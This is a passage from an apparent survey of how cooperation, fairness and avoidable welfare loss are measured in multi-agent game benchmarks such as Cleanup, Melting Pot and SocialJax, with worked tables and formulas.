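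Wei and colleagues tested two agents in a hard version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. Their method trains each agent to value both agents' returns and to prefer an even split. They compared it with selfish agents, agents trained on the group's average reward, and agents with inequity aversion. They report averages over ten runs.

| What the agents were trained on | U | E | C | M | U/C |
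|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| The group's average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

The pair of agents trained on the group's average reward cleaned almost as much as the pair trained on altruism and fairness, with about 280 cleaning actions in 1,000 steps compared with 300. But one agent did all the cleaning in the first pair, and that pair earned about 180 points, compared with 310 for the other. The two methods look about equally good by number of cleaning actions, but they differ in reward per cleaning action (last column).

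With two agents, we can estimate each agent's harvest from U and E. An E of 0.34 on Wei and colleagues' scale means that one agent gets about 83% of the total harvest and the other gets about 17%.

| What the agents were trained on | Larger harvest | Smaller harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 191 | 119 |
| The group's average reward | 175 | 5 |
| Own reward only | 100 | 20 |

Training on the group's average reward raised the total by half compared with selfish training, but the smaller harvest dropped from 20 to 5. This makes sense because an agent rewarded with the group's average gets the same reward whichever of the two picks the apples. In the split of 191 and 119, both the larger and the smaller harvest are higher than under selfish or group-average training. Since the two agents are interchangeable, both of those other results are avoidable welfare losses, and fines aren't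 needed to explain them.

A low M does not always mean a loss. If two of five agents share all the cleaning equally, as they roughly did in Hughes and colleagues' successful groups, M is only 0.25. Cleaning can also be easy enough for one agent to handle. With a reliable beam, Wei and colleagues' method produced one cleaner and one free-rider in four of ten runs, compared with one of ten in the hard version. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning action at least 50 times per episode.

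The amount of work and its distribution can also change separately. When Wei and colleagues strengthened the agents' preference for fairness, C hardly changed while M and E rose. When they made the agents more altruistic, C and M rose together, but M and E collapsed once the agents gave almost no weight to their own reward.

Guo and colleagues use a measure that is easier to interpret for larger groups, the effective number of cleaners. It equals $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the waste removed. It is 5 when five agents clean equally, 2 when two agents split the work evenly, and 1 when one agent does all the work. They applied it to teams of five language models in OpenCleanup, where the agents must also discover which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste.

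The effective number of cleaners fell over the five trials for nearly every model. This could mean that agents were specialising or that more of them were free-riding, in which case total cleaning would also fall. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning, and their returns stayed high. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and got lower returns. After a good trial, some agents had written in their notes that they could leave the cleaning to others.

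When the mixed team from OpenHarvest played OpenCleanup, the Claude Opus 5.5 agent did a growing share of the cleaning, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped. By collective return, the team did well, eating more apples than any single-model team except the one made up of Claude Opus 5.5 agents. But the models that cleaned least gained the most, and the Claude agent earned far less than it had among copies of itself.

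## Melting Pot: scoring the tested agents, and what a zap means

How much the Claude agent earned in OpenCleanup depended on its partners. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games from DeepMind, is designed to test for this. Researchers train a group of agents in a game and then measure how well they do alongside some players they didn't train with. Melting Pot's main score includes only the rewards of the agents under test, unlike collective return in Gathering, Harvest and Cleanup, which includes every player's reward.

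### A game plus strangers

Melting Pot calls the physical part of a game (its map, objects and rules) a substrate. To make a test scenario, Melting Pot adds a background population of pretrained agents. The agents under test are the focal population. Researchers can train focal agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but never with the background players. The focal agents don't learn during the test.

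*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* explains the purpose with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so they have to work in both cases. The scenarios come in different modes:

- In visitor mode, background players outnumber focal players. These scenarios often test whether a newcomer can pick up the majority's conventions.
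- In resident mode, focal players are the majority. These scenarios usually test whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In universalization mode, there are no strangers. A single policy from the focal population controls every player, as a test of what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

Universalization, in which copies of one agent take every place, can reveal a division of labour among agents that trained together. In a game called Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players have to keep two chemical reactions running. Agents trained with OPRE, a learning algorithm designed for multi-agent games, averaged 237.9 points each when they played with the agents they had trained with, but 1.5 under universalization, because some had learned to rely on others for part of the work.

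The arrangement with two cleaners and three pickers in Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup would have the same problem, because five copies of a picker would leave the river dirty and eat nothing.

The designers trained the background players with extra rewards or penalties. To get pacifists for an apple game, they penalised agents for using the beam. For more complicated behaviour, they trained several simple skills and joined them with a short program, as they did for a player that cleans the river only when others are cleaning.

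*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite from about 85 scenarios to more than 250. Its protocol keeps the visitor and resident modes.

### Whose reward counts

The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average return of the focal players. With $N$ players, of whom $m$ are focal, it is

$$\bar{R}_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[R^i\right],$$

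where $c_i$ is 1 if player $i$ is focal and 0 if it belongs to the background. Multiplying by $c_i$ removes the background players from the sum.

Suppose a researcher tests two focal populations in the same scenario, which has two focal players and six background players. With the first population, every player earns 50 points. With the second, each focal player earns 70 and each background player earns 40.

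| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Return of each focal player | 50 | 70 |
| Return of each background player | 50 | 40 |
| Focal per-capita return | 50 | 70 |
| Background per-capita return | 50 | 40 |
| Sum of all returns | 400 | 380 |

The score rises by 20 points per focal player, while the group as a whole loses 20 points. If these are the only two feasible outcomes, this isn't an avoidable welfare loss, because the focal players would be worse off under the first outcome. It may or may not involve costly harm, since the focal players could have spent time attacking the others or could have picked apples faster.

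The mix of focal and background players determines how far the score can diverge from total welfare. If two of eight players are focal and each gains 20 points, total welfare still falls if the six background players each lose more than 6.67. If six of the eight are focal, the two background players would each have to lose more than 60. When there are no background players, the score is collective return divided by the number of players.

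The rules of Coins, a two-player game in the suite, create this divergence. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. In one scenario, the background player only takes coins in its own colour. Agapiou and colleagues note that the focal player then maximises its score by ignoring colour.

Suppose 100 coins appear, 50 in each colour. If both players collect only their own colour, each earns 50. If the focal player also takes 25 of its partner's coins, it earns 75. The partner collects the other 25 but loses 50 points, so it finishes at −25. Taking the coins therefore raises the focal player's score by half but reduces the total from 100 to 50.

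Agapiou and colleagues chose the focal score to have one clear measure for comparing algorithms across the whole suite. Many other sensible metrics fail in some of the games. For example, total return is always zero in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

This is a good reason not to rank algorithms by total return. But every outcome of a zero-sum game is Pareto-efficient, so a constant total correctly reflects that the players wasted no welfare. Most of Melting Pot's games are not zero-sum, so their totals vary with the players' behaviour, and researchers could report them alongside the focal score.

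The focal score also doesn't measure how evenly rewards are divided among the focal players. In one version of Commons Harvest, an agent can guard a room full of apples and keep the others out. Agents could instead take turns harvesting, which might bring in just as much with less inequality. Agapiou and colleagues had never seen agents learn this, and they acknowledge that it wouldn't earn a higher focal score.

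### Measuring the effect on strangers

The designers recommend two secondary metrics for measuring how the focal agents affect others. One is the background per-capita return, which is the average return of the background players. If it falls, the focal agents could be doing well at the background players' expense. The other is the inequality of returns among background players.

An appendix to the 2021 paper reports both for three learning algorithms. Each algorithm has a selfish version, which learns from the agent's own reward, and a "prosocial" version, which learns from the group's average reward. Background players earned more on average when they played with prosocial agents. The exceptions were Chemistry and a cooking game, in which the prosocial agents had failed to learn their part of the task.

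Prosocial agents usually didn't make the background players' returns less equal either. In a game based on Chicken, they greatly raised those returns but made them slightly less equal, probably because only some background players found a cooperator to exploit.

The equality measure in this appendix replaces negative returns with zero before applying the usual formula. This keeps its values between 0 and 1 and avoids the absurd results that negative returns can produce, but it also hides the size of a loss. Two background players with returns of 10 and −8 get the same equality of 0.5 as two with returns of 10 and −100.

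The paper gives the measure a value of 0 when only one background player has a positive return, but its formula has the same nonzero minimum as Perolat and colleagues' original. With four background players, the value would be 0.25.

The analysis leaves out resident-mode scenarios because they have few background players to average over. In these scenarios, a majority of tested agents could jointly target one or two unfamiliar players, so the published averages omit some of the cases most worth checking for harm.

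### Agents that learned to share

In 2021, agents trained on the group's average reward usually did better among themselves but worse among strangers, even in games about cooperation. The table gives focal per-capita returns for the two versions of OPRE. In Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma, eight players collect items that stand for moves in the classic matrix game, then use a beam to start an encounter with another player.

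| Game | Other players | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest: Open | no strangers | 16.2 | 64.0 |
| | 2 strangers out of 16 | 16.1 | 23.7 |
| | 6 strangers out of 16 | 16.7 | 10.4 |
| Clean Up | no strangers | 0.0 | 72.8 |
| | 3 free-riding strangers out of 7 | 0.0 | 18.7 |
| Stag Hunt | no strangers | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| | 7 strangers who choose hare | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | no strangers | 7.1 | 22.8 |
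| | 7 strangers who cooperate | 28.2 | 5.5 |

In Commons Harvest, the prosocial agents harvested about four times as much as the selfish ones when they played among themselves. Most of this advantage disappeared with two strangers present, who zap other players and over-harvest. With six strangers, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones, probably because the strangers took the apples that the prosocial agents had left to regrow.

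The low prosocial scores in the last two games mean different things. In Stag Hunt, two players who both choose stag get 4 points each, but a player who chooses stag against hare gets nothing. A player who chooses hare always gets 2. An agent that keeps choosing stag among hare hunters therefore gives up 2 points in each encounter. This avoidable loss doesn't benefit its partner, who gets 2 from the encounter either way.

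In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the strangers all cooperate, and a visitor gets a high score by exploiting them. Under the 2021 rules, the player with the lower payoff lost its items and left the game for 200 steps, so a defector could beat one cooperator after another while its victims got nothing and had to sit out. This helps explain scores of 28.2 and 5.5. The payoffs alone seem too close to produce that gap, because defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points and cooperating with one earns 3. A prosocial visitor scored less but did less damage, so calling it "less robust" is accurate about its score but misleading about its effect on the group.

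Agapiou and colleagues again found that prosocial agents did worse overall, this time with three training runs per game instead of one. But they did best in several games, including Clean Up, two versions of Commons Harvest, and the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt games. The rules had since changed so that both players leave after an encounter, and a defector can no longer stay in play while its victims sit out. This may explain part of the difference.

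The algorithms' ranking also changed. V-MPO came first and A3C last in 2021, but a modified A3C came first in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a component that keeps rewards of very different sizes on a common scale, which V-MPO already had in 2021 and A3C didn't. They warn against treating the results as a definitive comparison.

### What a normalised score hides

Raw returns from different games can't be averaged directly, because a good result may be 5 points in one game and 500 in another. Melting Pot therefore rescales them:

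$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent's return} - \text{worst return}}{\text{best return} - \text{worst return}}.$$

The worst and best returns come from the agents the researchers tested in that scenario. The worst often comes from an agent that acts at random. The best often comes from an "exploiter", which trains directly on the test scenario to maximise its own reward.

A high score after rescaling doesn't necessarily mean the agents cooperated well. In Coins, random play produced such a large negative return that every trained agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. If random play earns −200, mutual defection 0 and mutual cooperation 50, defectors score 200/250, or 0.8. If no tested agent cooperates, the best return is 0 and the same defectors score the maximum of 1.

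Exploiters can also fail in games that require cooperation. In the Clean Up scenario with three free-riders, the exploiters earned 0.0 because each was trained only on its own reward and the river stayed dirty. The 2021 paper suggests using exploiters that share rewards within their group as a better upper bound. That would be closer to how Willis and colleagues train agents, on the group's total reward.

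### The contests

A later contest used Melting Pot to compare entries from 23 teams. Its final round had 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond the high score*). The score was again the focal per-capita return, rescaled so that the best Melting Pot 2.0 baseline scored 1 and the worst scored 0.

Tešić and colleagues wanted to know whether high-scoring entries were good at cooperating. They labelled each scenario with the cooperative abilities it requires, then used a statistical model to estimate each entry's abilities from its scores. An entry that does well only in scenarios requiring little cooperative ability gets a low estimate, even if its average score is high.

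The top entries were more likely to get high scores in scenarios that didn't require cooperative abilities, and some lower-scoring entries appeared to cooperate better. The winner used hard-coded policies for particular games. Tešić and colleagues suggest that at least one leading team may have optimised for conditions where cooperation wasn't needed. Their estimates depend on how they labelled the scenarios, and they recommend refining those labels. Even so, the contest ranking is weak evidence of how well the entries cooperate.

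*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies the visitor and resident modes to language models. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a "game master" program decides what happens when agents act. The 2024 Concordia contest had five settings, including haggling, a labour dispute and a group of friends choosing a pub. Teams submitted only the code around the language model, such as its memory, so they couldn't win by paying for a stronger model.

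This protocol is meant to remove the incentive to exploit generous strangers. Its designers choose scenarios in which the focal agent can reach its own goal only by finding gains for others too. They also decide in advance which strategies count as cooperative, and define an ideal score based on the proportion of agents that play them. This makes a high score easier to interpret than in Melting Pot, if one accepts their choice of cooperative strategies. The agents had moderate success at negotiation but did poorly when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

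Some papers use the games from Melting Pot but not its test, which places agents with unfamiliar players. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, trains and evaluates agents in four of the games and gives every agent the sum of all the rewards. Since the agents then have identical interests, their scores aren't evidence of how they would handle a conflict.

### One beam, many effects

Melting Pot calls firing a beam at another player "zapping", but the word covers very different actions. The table shows what a zap does in six groups of games in the 2022 version, plus the Prisoner's Dilemma game.

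| Game | What happens to the target | Type of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | leaves the game and later returns, possibly outside the room it was guarding | temporary removal |
| Clean Up | leaves the game for 50 steps | temporary removal |
| Territory | after two hits, leaves for the rest of the episode and loses all its walls; a wall hit twice is gone for good | permanent removal or destroyed resource |
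| Allelopathic Harvest | first hit: freezes for 25 steps; second hit within 50 steps: leaves for 25 steps and loses 10 points | freezing, then removal and a fine |
| Predator-Prey | a predator eats it, and it returns after 200 steps | ordinary play for prey, removal of a rival for predators |
| Paintball | loses health and eventually leaves the game; the beam also paints the ground | ordinary play |
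| Prisoner's Dilemma | both players receive payoffs, then both leave for 5 or 50 steps | ordinary play |

Even games with familiar names have new rules in Melting Pot. In Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup, the beam took 50 points from its target. In Melting Pot's Clean Up, the target loses no points but cannot play for 50 steps. Territory also changed between Melting Pot's editions, from one hit to remove a player in 2021 to two in 2022.

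In Paintball, two teams fight over a flag or a hill, and players can't hit their teammates. They have to fire to paint the ground, move freely and win, so a team that never fired would be playing badly rather than peacefully. The fight is a conflict in the economists' sense, because the teams put effort into working against each other. But it can't lower the total reward, because one team gains whatever the other loses.

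Agapiou and colleagues describe the attacks in Predator-Prey as eating and don't mention a zap. A predator gets a reward for eating prey, so this is similar to picking an apple that someone else wanted. Predators can also eat each other, for no reward. They may do this to remove a competitor, and it is costly harm. It can also backfire, because more prey escape when fewer predators guard the exits. A simple count of meals would combine eating prey with eating other predators.

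### Ten hits in different games

The effects differ so much that a combined zap count is meaningless. Suppose agents land ten hits early in an episode, with 800 steps left. In the table, an agent-step is one step during which one agent is frozen or out of the game.

| Game and targets | Agent-steps lost | Direct effect on total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up: ten hits on players | 500 | none |
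| Territory: five players, two hits each | 4,000 | none |
| Territory: five walls, two hits each | 0 | up to 40 points lost over time |
| Allelopathic Harvest: ten players, one hit each | 250 | none |
| Allelopathic Harvest: five players, two hits each | up to 250 | 50 points lost |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 50-step version: ten meetings of cooperators | 1,000 | about 60 points gained |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 50-step version: ten meetings of defectors | 1,000 | about 20 points gained |

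In Territory, players earn reward by painting walls in their own colour. A painted wall gives its owner 0.01 points per step on average, or 8 points over 800 steps. It takes ten hits to destroy five walls or to eliminate five players. Destroying the walls causes a welfare loss of up to 40 points, because nobody can earn reward from them any more. Eliminating the players does far greater harm to the victims, who lose everything they would have earned, but the survivors can repaint the victims' walls and collect much of that reward.

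Peace, the average number of agents not in time-out, has a similar problem because it can fall more when agents cooperate than when they attack. Over 1,000 steps, the ten hits in Clean Up lower it by 0.5. Ten meetings between cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which profit both players, lower it by 1 if both players' absences count as time-outs.

In another game, Gift Refinements, players use a beam to give tokens away. A player who hits someone with it loses one token, and the target usually receives three, each worth as much as the one given up. The designers call this gifting, not zapping, but a program that counted every beam hit in the suite would include these gifts.

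Rescaling each game's zap rates to a 0–1 range before averaging them wouldn't help, because a high rate would still mean attacks in one game and cooperation in another.

### Zaps that enforce a convention

In Allelopathic Harvest, zapping can be a punishment for breaking a convention. Sixteen players share 348 berry plants, which start evenly split between red, green and blue. Eight players prefer red berries and eight prefer green. A berry in a player's preferred colour is worth 2 points, and any other berry is worth 1. Players can replant unripe berries in another colour.

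Each unripe berry ripens with a probability of $5 \times 10^{-6}\,b$ per step, where $b$ is the number of plants in its colour. Berries therefore ripen fastest when everyone plants the same colour. With $b_c$ plants in colour $c$, the expected number of berries that ripen per step is

$$5 \times 10^{-6} \sum_c b_c^2,$$

as long as players eat each berry as soon as it ripens. This comes to about 0.20 berries per step for the original mix and 0.61 for a single colour.

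The next table shows the points each group of eight would earn in 1,000 steps. It assumes players eat their own colour when both preferred colours are available, and that the two groups share the remaining berries equally. It leaves out the time spent planting.

| Plants | Players who prefer red | Players who prefer green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 168 | 168 | 336 |
| Half red, half green | 303 | 303 | 606 |
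| All red | 606 | 303 | 908 |

If each side insists on its own colour, they end up with half red and half green, which is Pareto-inefficient. Moving to all red would double the first group's points without reducing the second group's, and moving to all green would do the same for the second group. Disagreement over colour can therefore cause an avoidable welfare loss even if no one zaps anyone.

Once a group has settled on red, a few players who keep planting green slow ripening for everyone. If they turn 20 of the 348 plants green, about 66 fewer berries ripen over 1,000 steps. A green planter hit twice loses 10 points and up to 50 steps of play. If that stops the replanting, the group could easily see a net gain.

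Agapiou and colleagues include a scenario for this situation, with fourteen focal players and two strangers. If the strangers plant against the group's convention, the focal players are supposed to punish them. In a visitor scenario, four focal players who prefer red join twelve strangers who plant green. The focal players do best to accept green, because continuing to plant red would make everyone worse off. Zapping someone for planting a different colour can therefore help or hurt the group, depending on which colour most players already plant.

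These scenario descriptions explain what the designers expect good agents to do, but they don't show that any particular zap was a punishment, since players can also zap each other to compete for berries. The game provides some clues about why a player zapped. A player takes on the colour it last planted, and sometimes turns white after eating. The software also records events such as one player hitting another.

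A researcher could use this information to sort the zaps. A hit on someone who has just planted against the majority colour might be a punishment, especially if the shooter had no ripe berry nearby to gain. A hit on a white player might be a punishment for eating without planting, or an attempt to get its berries. The target's later behaviour would be further evidence, but a player might stop planting green only because it is frozen.

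In Territory, even zapping a mostly peaceful player can count as useful. In one scenario from 2021, eight focal players meet a stranger who paints as many walls as it can but rarely fires. According to the 2021 paper, the right response is often to zap the stranger early, so that the others can divide the land by their own convention. This may count as enforcing a norm, but it removes the stranger for the rest of the episode. The focal score can rise as a result, and it does not include the stranger's loss.

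In a later Territory scenario, one focal player meets eight strangers who do nothing. It can eliminate them and claim the whole map. The strangers would have earned nothing anyway, so these hits don't lower anyone's reward, even though someone counting zaps would see severe conflict.

Players can also punish each other to enforce cooperation without using a beam, and a count of zaps misses this. In Coins, one background player responds to a stolen coin by going after coins in the thief's colour for 50 steps, even though this lowers its own return. If the thief stops, the player takes coins of either colour for another 50 steps and then goes back to cooperating.

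## SocialJax: how much of the loss could have been avoided

To measure avoidable welfare loss, we need a reference level, a return that the same group could have reached in the same game. A collective return of 40 is good if the agents could have reached only 41, but not if they could have reached 120. Researchers usually find a reference level by retraining agents with different rewards and measuring how much more they collect. SocialJax, a suite of nine games from Guo and colleagues, speeds this up by running thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. Agents train in it at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot.

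### Nine games with selfish and shared rewards

SocialJax adapts most of its games from Melting Pot. The suite has Coins, three maps of Commons Harvest, Clean Up, Gift Refinement, a Prisoner's Dilemma game, Coop Mining and Mushrooms. In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for 1 point, but two to four agents who mine the same gold within three steps get 8 points each. In Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2 points, split among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3 points, split among the other four.

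Guo and colleagues used PPO to train some agents on their own rewards and others on the group's total. They also tried three mixtures, in which another agent's point counted for 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 as much as the agent's own. The table gives average collective returns, and the loss is the difference between the selfish agents' return and the highest return.

| Game | Own reward | Fully shared reward | Best of all settings | Loss |
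|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 164 | 164 | 125 (76%) |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 420 | 420 | 353 (84%) |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 338 | 338 | 267 (79%) |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 342 | 342 | 273 (80%) |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 | 1,780 | 1,780 (100%) |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 | 741 | 295 (40%) |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 398 | 415 | 183 (44%) |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 505 | 505 | 400 (79%) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 144 | 227 | 260 | 116 (45%) |

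In Coins, the selfish agents lost nearly all of the 125 points by taking coins in their partner's colour. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is in the partner's colour, which lowers the total by 1. The selfish agents collected about 101 coins in their own colours, so to finish with a total of 39 they must have taken about 62 in their partner's. That makes 163 coins, almost exactly as many as the sharing agents collected, so the loss didn't come from collecting fewer coins. This welfare loss was avoidable, but the agents didn't give up reward to harm their partners, because every coin rewarded the agent that took it.

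SocialJax also has a behavioural metric for each game, such as the number of own-colour coins, blue mushrooms eaten or polluted tiles cleaned. None is a count of zaps or time-outs, so they don't measure costly harm. They can also improve while welfare falls. In Commons Harvest, the metric is the number of apples left on the map. Guo and colleagues trained some agents with social value orientation (SVO), which rewards an agent for staying close to a chosen balance between its own reward and the others' average. At the most altruistic setting, SVO agents left more apples than fully sharing agents on all three maps but collected fewer, because they sometimes held back to let others pick.

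The measured loss also depends on which agents are treated as selfish. At the SVO setting that Guo and colleagues call individualistic, the formula penalises an agent whenever the others earn anything, which is closer to spite than to indifference. Agents trained at this setting collected 6 points in Mushrooms, compared with 232 for agents trained only on their own reward. Using the individualistic agents as the selfish group would more than double the measured loss.

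### How the reference changes the loss

Suppose selfish agents in a game reach a collective return of 40, agents with a shared reward reach 90, and a handwritten policy reaches 120.

| Reference | Measured loss | Share of the reference lost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-reward agents: 90 | 50 | 56% |
| Hand-written policy: 120 | 80 | 67% |

The selfish agents behave identically in both rows. Both losses are lower bounds. If any policies reach 90, the maximum is at least 90 and the loss is at least 50. Agents that stop improving at 90 may have settled into a mediocre routine, so a higher score may still be possible. If someone finds a policy that reaches 120, the bound on the loss rises to 80, and a later policy that reaches 150 would raise it to 110.

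In Clean Up, the loss would be 970 if measured against agents trained on the fully shared reward. Agents that valued another's point at half of their own did much better, and using them as the reference raises the loss to 1,780. Guo and colleagues suggest that a fully shared reward makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions helped, and lets lazy agents benefit from others' work. Commons Harvest provides similar evidence, since one agent alone collected more than a group of seven trained on the group's total.

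A hand-written policy can also be a weak reference. In Gallego's version of Gathering, a hand-coded program that walks to the nearest apple had a U of 1.29, while the best programs from a language model averaged 4.59. A simple learning algorithm had a U of 0.77, so its loss was 0.52 measured against the hand-coded program and 3.82 measured against the language model's programs.

The lower bound holds only if the reference policy has the same view of the game and the same actions as the agents under study. Gallego's programs can access the full game state, while SocialJax's agents see only an area of 11 by 11 squares, so such a program might reach a return that the agents never could.

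Sometimes the rules also give a rough upper limit on the loss. In Gift Refinement, giving a token away triples it, and this can happen twice, so one collected token can yield at most 9 points. The selfish agents gave away almost nothing and earned 105 points, so they collected about 105 tokens, which could have yielded at most 945 points. If the agents couldn't have collected more tokens, the loss is between 400 and 840. It is probably below 840, since finding someone to give a token to takes time.

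### The self-interest level

The size of the loss doesn't tell us how hard it would be to get selfish agents to avoid it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, introduced a measure of that difficulty for matrix games. Every agent agrees to keep a share $s$ of its reward and to divide the rest equally among the others. With $n$ agents, agent $i$ ends up with

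$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

The self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep before cooperation stops being the better choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, an agent that keeps a share $s$ and faces a cooperator gets $3s + 3(1-s) = 3$ by cooperating and $4s$ by defecting. Facing a defector, it gets $4(1-s)$ by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when $s$ is below 0.75, so the self-interest level is 0.75. For the versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt in the same paper, it is two thirds.

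A higher level means that agents need to care less about one another, but levels from groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable. The level is 0.75 in the two-player game and 0.6 in one three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet in both, an agent at the threshold values its own point exactly three times as much as another player's point (0.75 against 0.25, and 0.6 against 0.2). This ratio is easier to compare across games than the level.

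In a Markov game, nobody can check every policy this way, so Willis and colleagues later estimated the level by training agents in Melting Pot games:

1. They trained one selfish agent alone, then added more players until the group was full.
2. They continued training the group while lowering $s$ in steps. An agent's own point first counted 20 times as much as another agent's, and by the end they counted equally.
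3. They repeated this with five random starts and recorded the collective reward at each value of $s$.
4. They found the value with the highest average reward, then chose the largest $s$ whose average was not statistically worse.

The test starts with selfish agents because they have to abandon a routine they have learned, which makes the test harder. Agents that already cooperate might simply keep cooperating.

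| Share of own reward kept | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 |
| Clean Up | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At the lower ends of these ranges, an agent's own point counts about 2.5 times as much as another agent's in Commons Harvest and twice as much in Clean Up.

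The estimate for Commons Harvest is based on a clear jump in reward. In Clean Up the reward rises gradually, so the estimate depends on the statistical test. The reward at 0.29 counted as worse than the reward at 0.25 because the p-value for the difference, 0.06, was below the threshold of 0.1. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the estimated level would have been 0.29.

Guo and colleagues didn't formally estimate the level, but they looked for the least sharing that achieved 95% of the best return. In Clean Up, this was again the setting where an agent's own point counts twice as much as another's. In Harvest: Open, only a fully shared reward reached 95%, and the next setting scored 393 of 420 points, or 94%.

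The self-interest level describes the game, not what the agents do in it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it is 0.75 whether the players cooperate and get 3 each or defect and get 1 each. If all the payoffs were ten times as large, the pair would lose 40 points by defecting instead of 4, but the level would still be 0.75. A low level means that selfish agents have strong reasons not to cooperate. It doesn't show that a particular group lost welfare, let alone that its members attacked each other.

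An estimate from training depends somewhat on the learners and where they start. When Willis and colleagues began with agents that had only played alone, the agents learned more slowly, but they learned to cooperate even while keeping slightly more than the estimated level.

Sharing rewards can also hide the fact that a higher total depends on one agent giving up its own rewards. In Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner after training with shared rewards and picked no apples. It gained because the others passed on part of their rewards. Without those transfers, the group's total would be the same, but the cleaner would get nothing, which is less than it would get under any arrangement where it picked apples for itself.

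### Low returns without a conflict of interest

Agents can also do badly without any conflict because they haven't learned the game. An agent that acts at random, for example, may find few apples. But lack of skill doesn't always lower the total. In Perolat and colleagues' commons game, agents acting at random collected more than twice as much as trained, greedy agents did at their lowest point.

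Willis and colleagues found a less obvious case in Externality Mushrooms, a close relative of the SocialJax game. Externality Mushrooms looks like a social dilemma because an agent immediately gets 1 point for eating a red mushroom but only 0.4 for eating a green one, which gives 2 points split among five agents. PPO agents that trained in a full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little.

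However, eating a green mushroom makes more green ones grow. Other agents eat those later, and everyone gets a share of the points. Even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green, but the benefit comes so late that training with PPO didn't lead to this behavior. Agents that started in smaller groups did learn to eat green. With two players, a green mushroom immediately gives its eater 1 point, as much as a red one.

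Sharing rewards didn't help the agents that had learned this way. The red-mushroom eaters could all have earned more, so their welfare loss was avoidable, but clashing interests didn't cause it.

This could explain part of SocialJax's result in Mushrooms, where sharing rewards raised the return from 232 to as much as 415. Under a fully shared reward, eating a green mushroom gives twice the immediate reward of eating a red one, so agents can learn to eat green mushrooms without looking far ahead. The return could rise because the game became easier to learn, even if there were little conflict of interest.

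The zero for selfish agents in Clean Up raises the same question. In SocialJax's Schelling diagram for the game, at least three cooperators have to clean before apples grow, so an agent that tries cleaning alone gets no reward. Willis and colleagues began with agents that already knew how to clean, and even their selfish agents tended to clean the river, though they let it get dirtier first. Some of SocialJax's loss of 1,780 may therefore have occurred because the agents never discovered what cleaning does.

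### Dividing the shortfall

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood) offers a way to separate these causes. In these games, each person delegates to a machine, so part of the framework deals with machines that don't share their owner's goals. That part doesn't apply to SocialJax, because its agents have no owners. The remaining parts deal with how far the agents' preferences differ, how well each agent pursues its own preferences, and how well the agents cooperate.

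In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a coast road. A car alone on the motorway gets 6, and a car alone on the coast road gets 2. If both take the motorway, each gets 3, and if both take the coast road, each gets 0.

- Each car's favourite outcome is worth 6 to it, but they can't both be alone on the motorway. The best attainable average is 4. The gap of 2 comes from differing preferences, and no amount of skill can close it.
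- Two competent, selfish cars both take the motorway, which pays more whatever the other does. They average 3, a further loss of 1.
- If both cars choose badly and end up on the coast road, they average 0, and lose another 3 through incompetence.

Only the last two losses are a shortfall from what the cars could have achieved together. With no owners involved, Sourbut and colleagues' bound on that shortfall simplifies to

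$$w_\star - w \le (w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1 - C)(w_\star - w_0).$$

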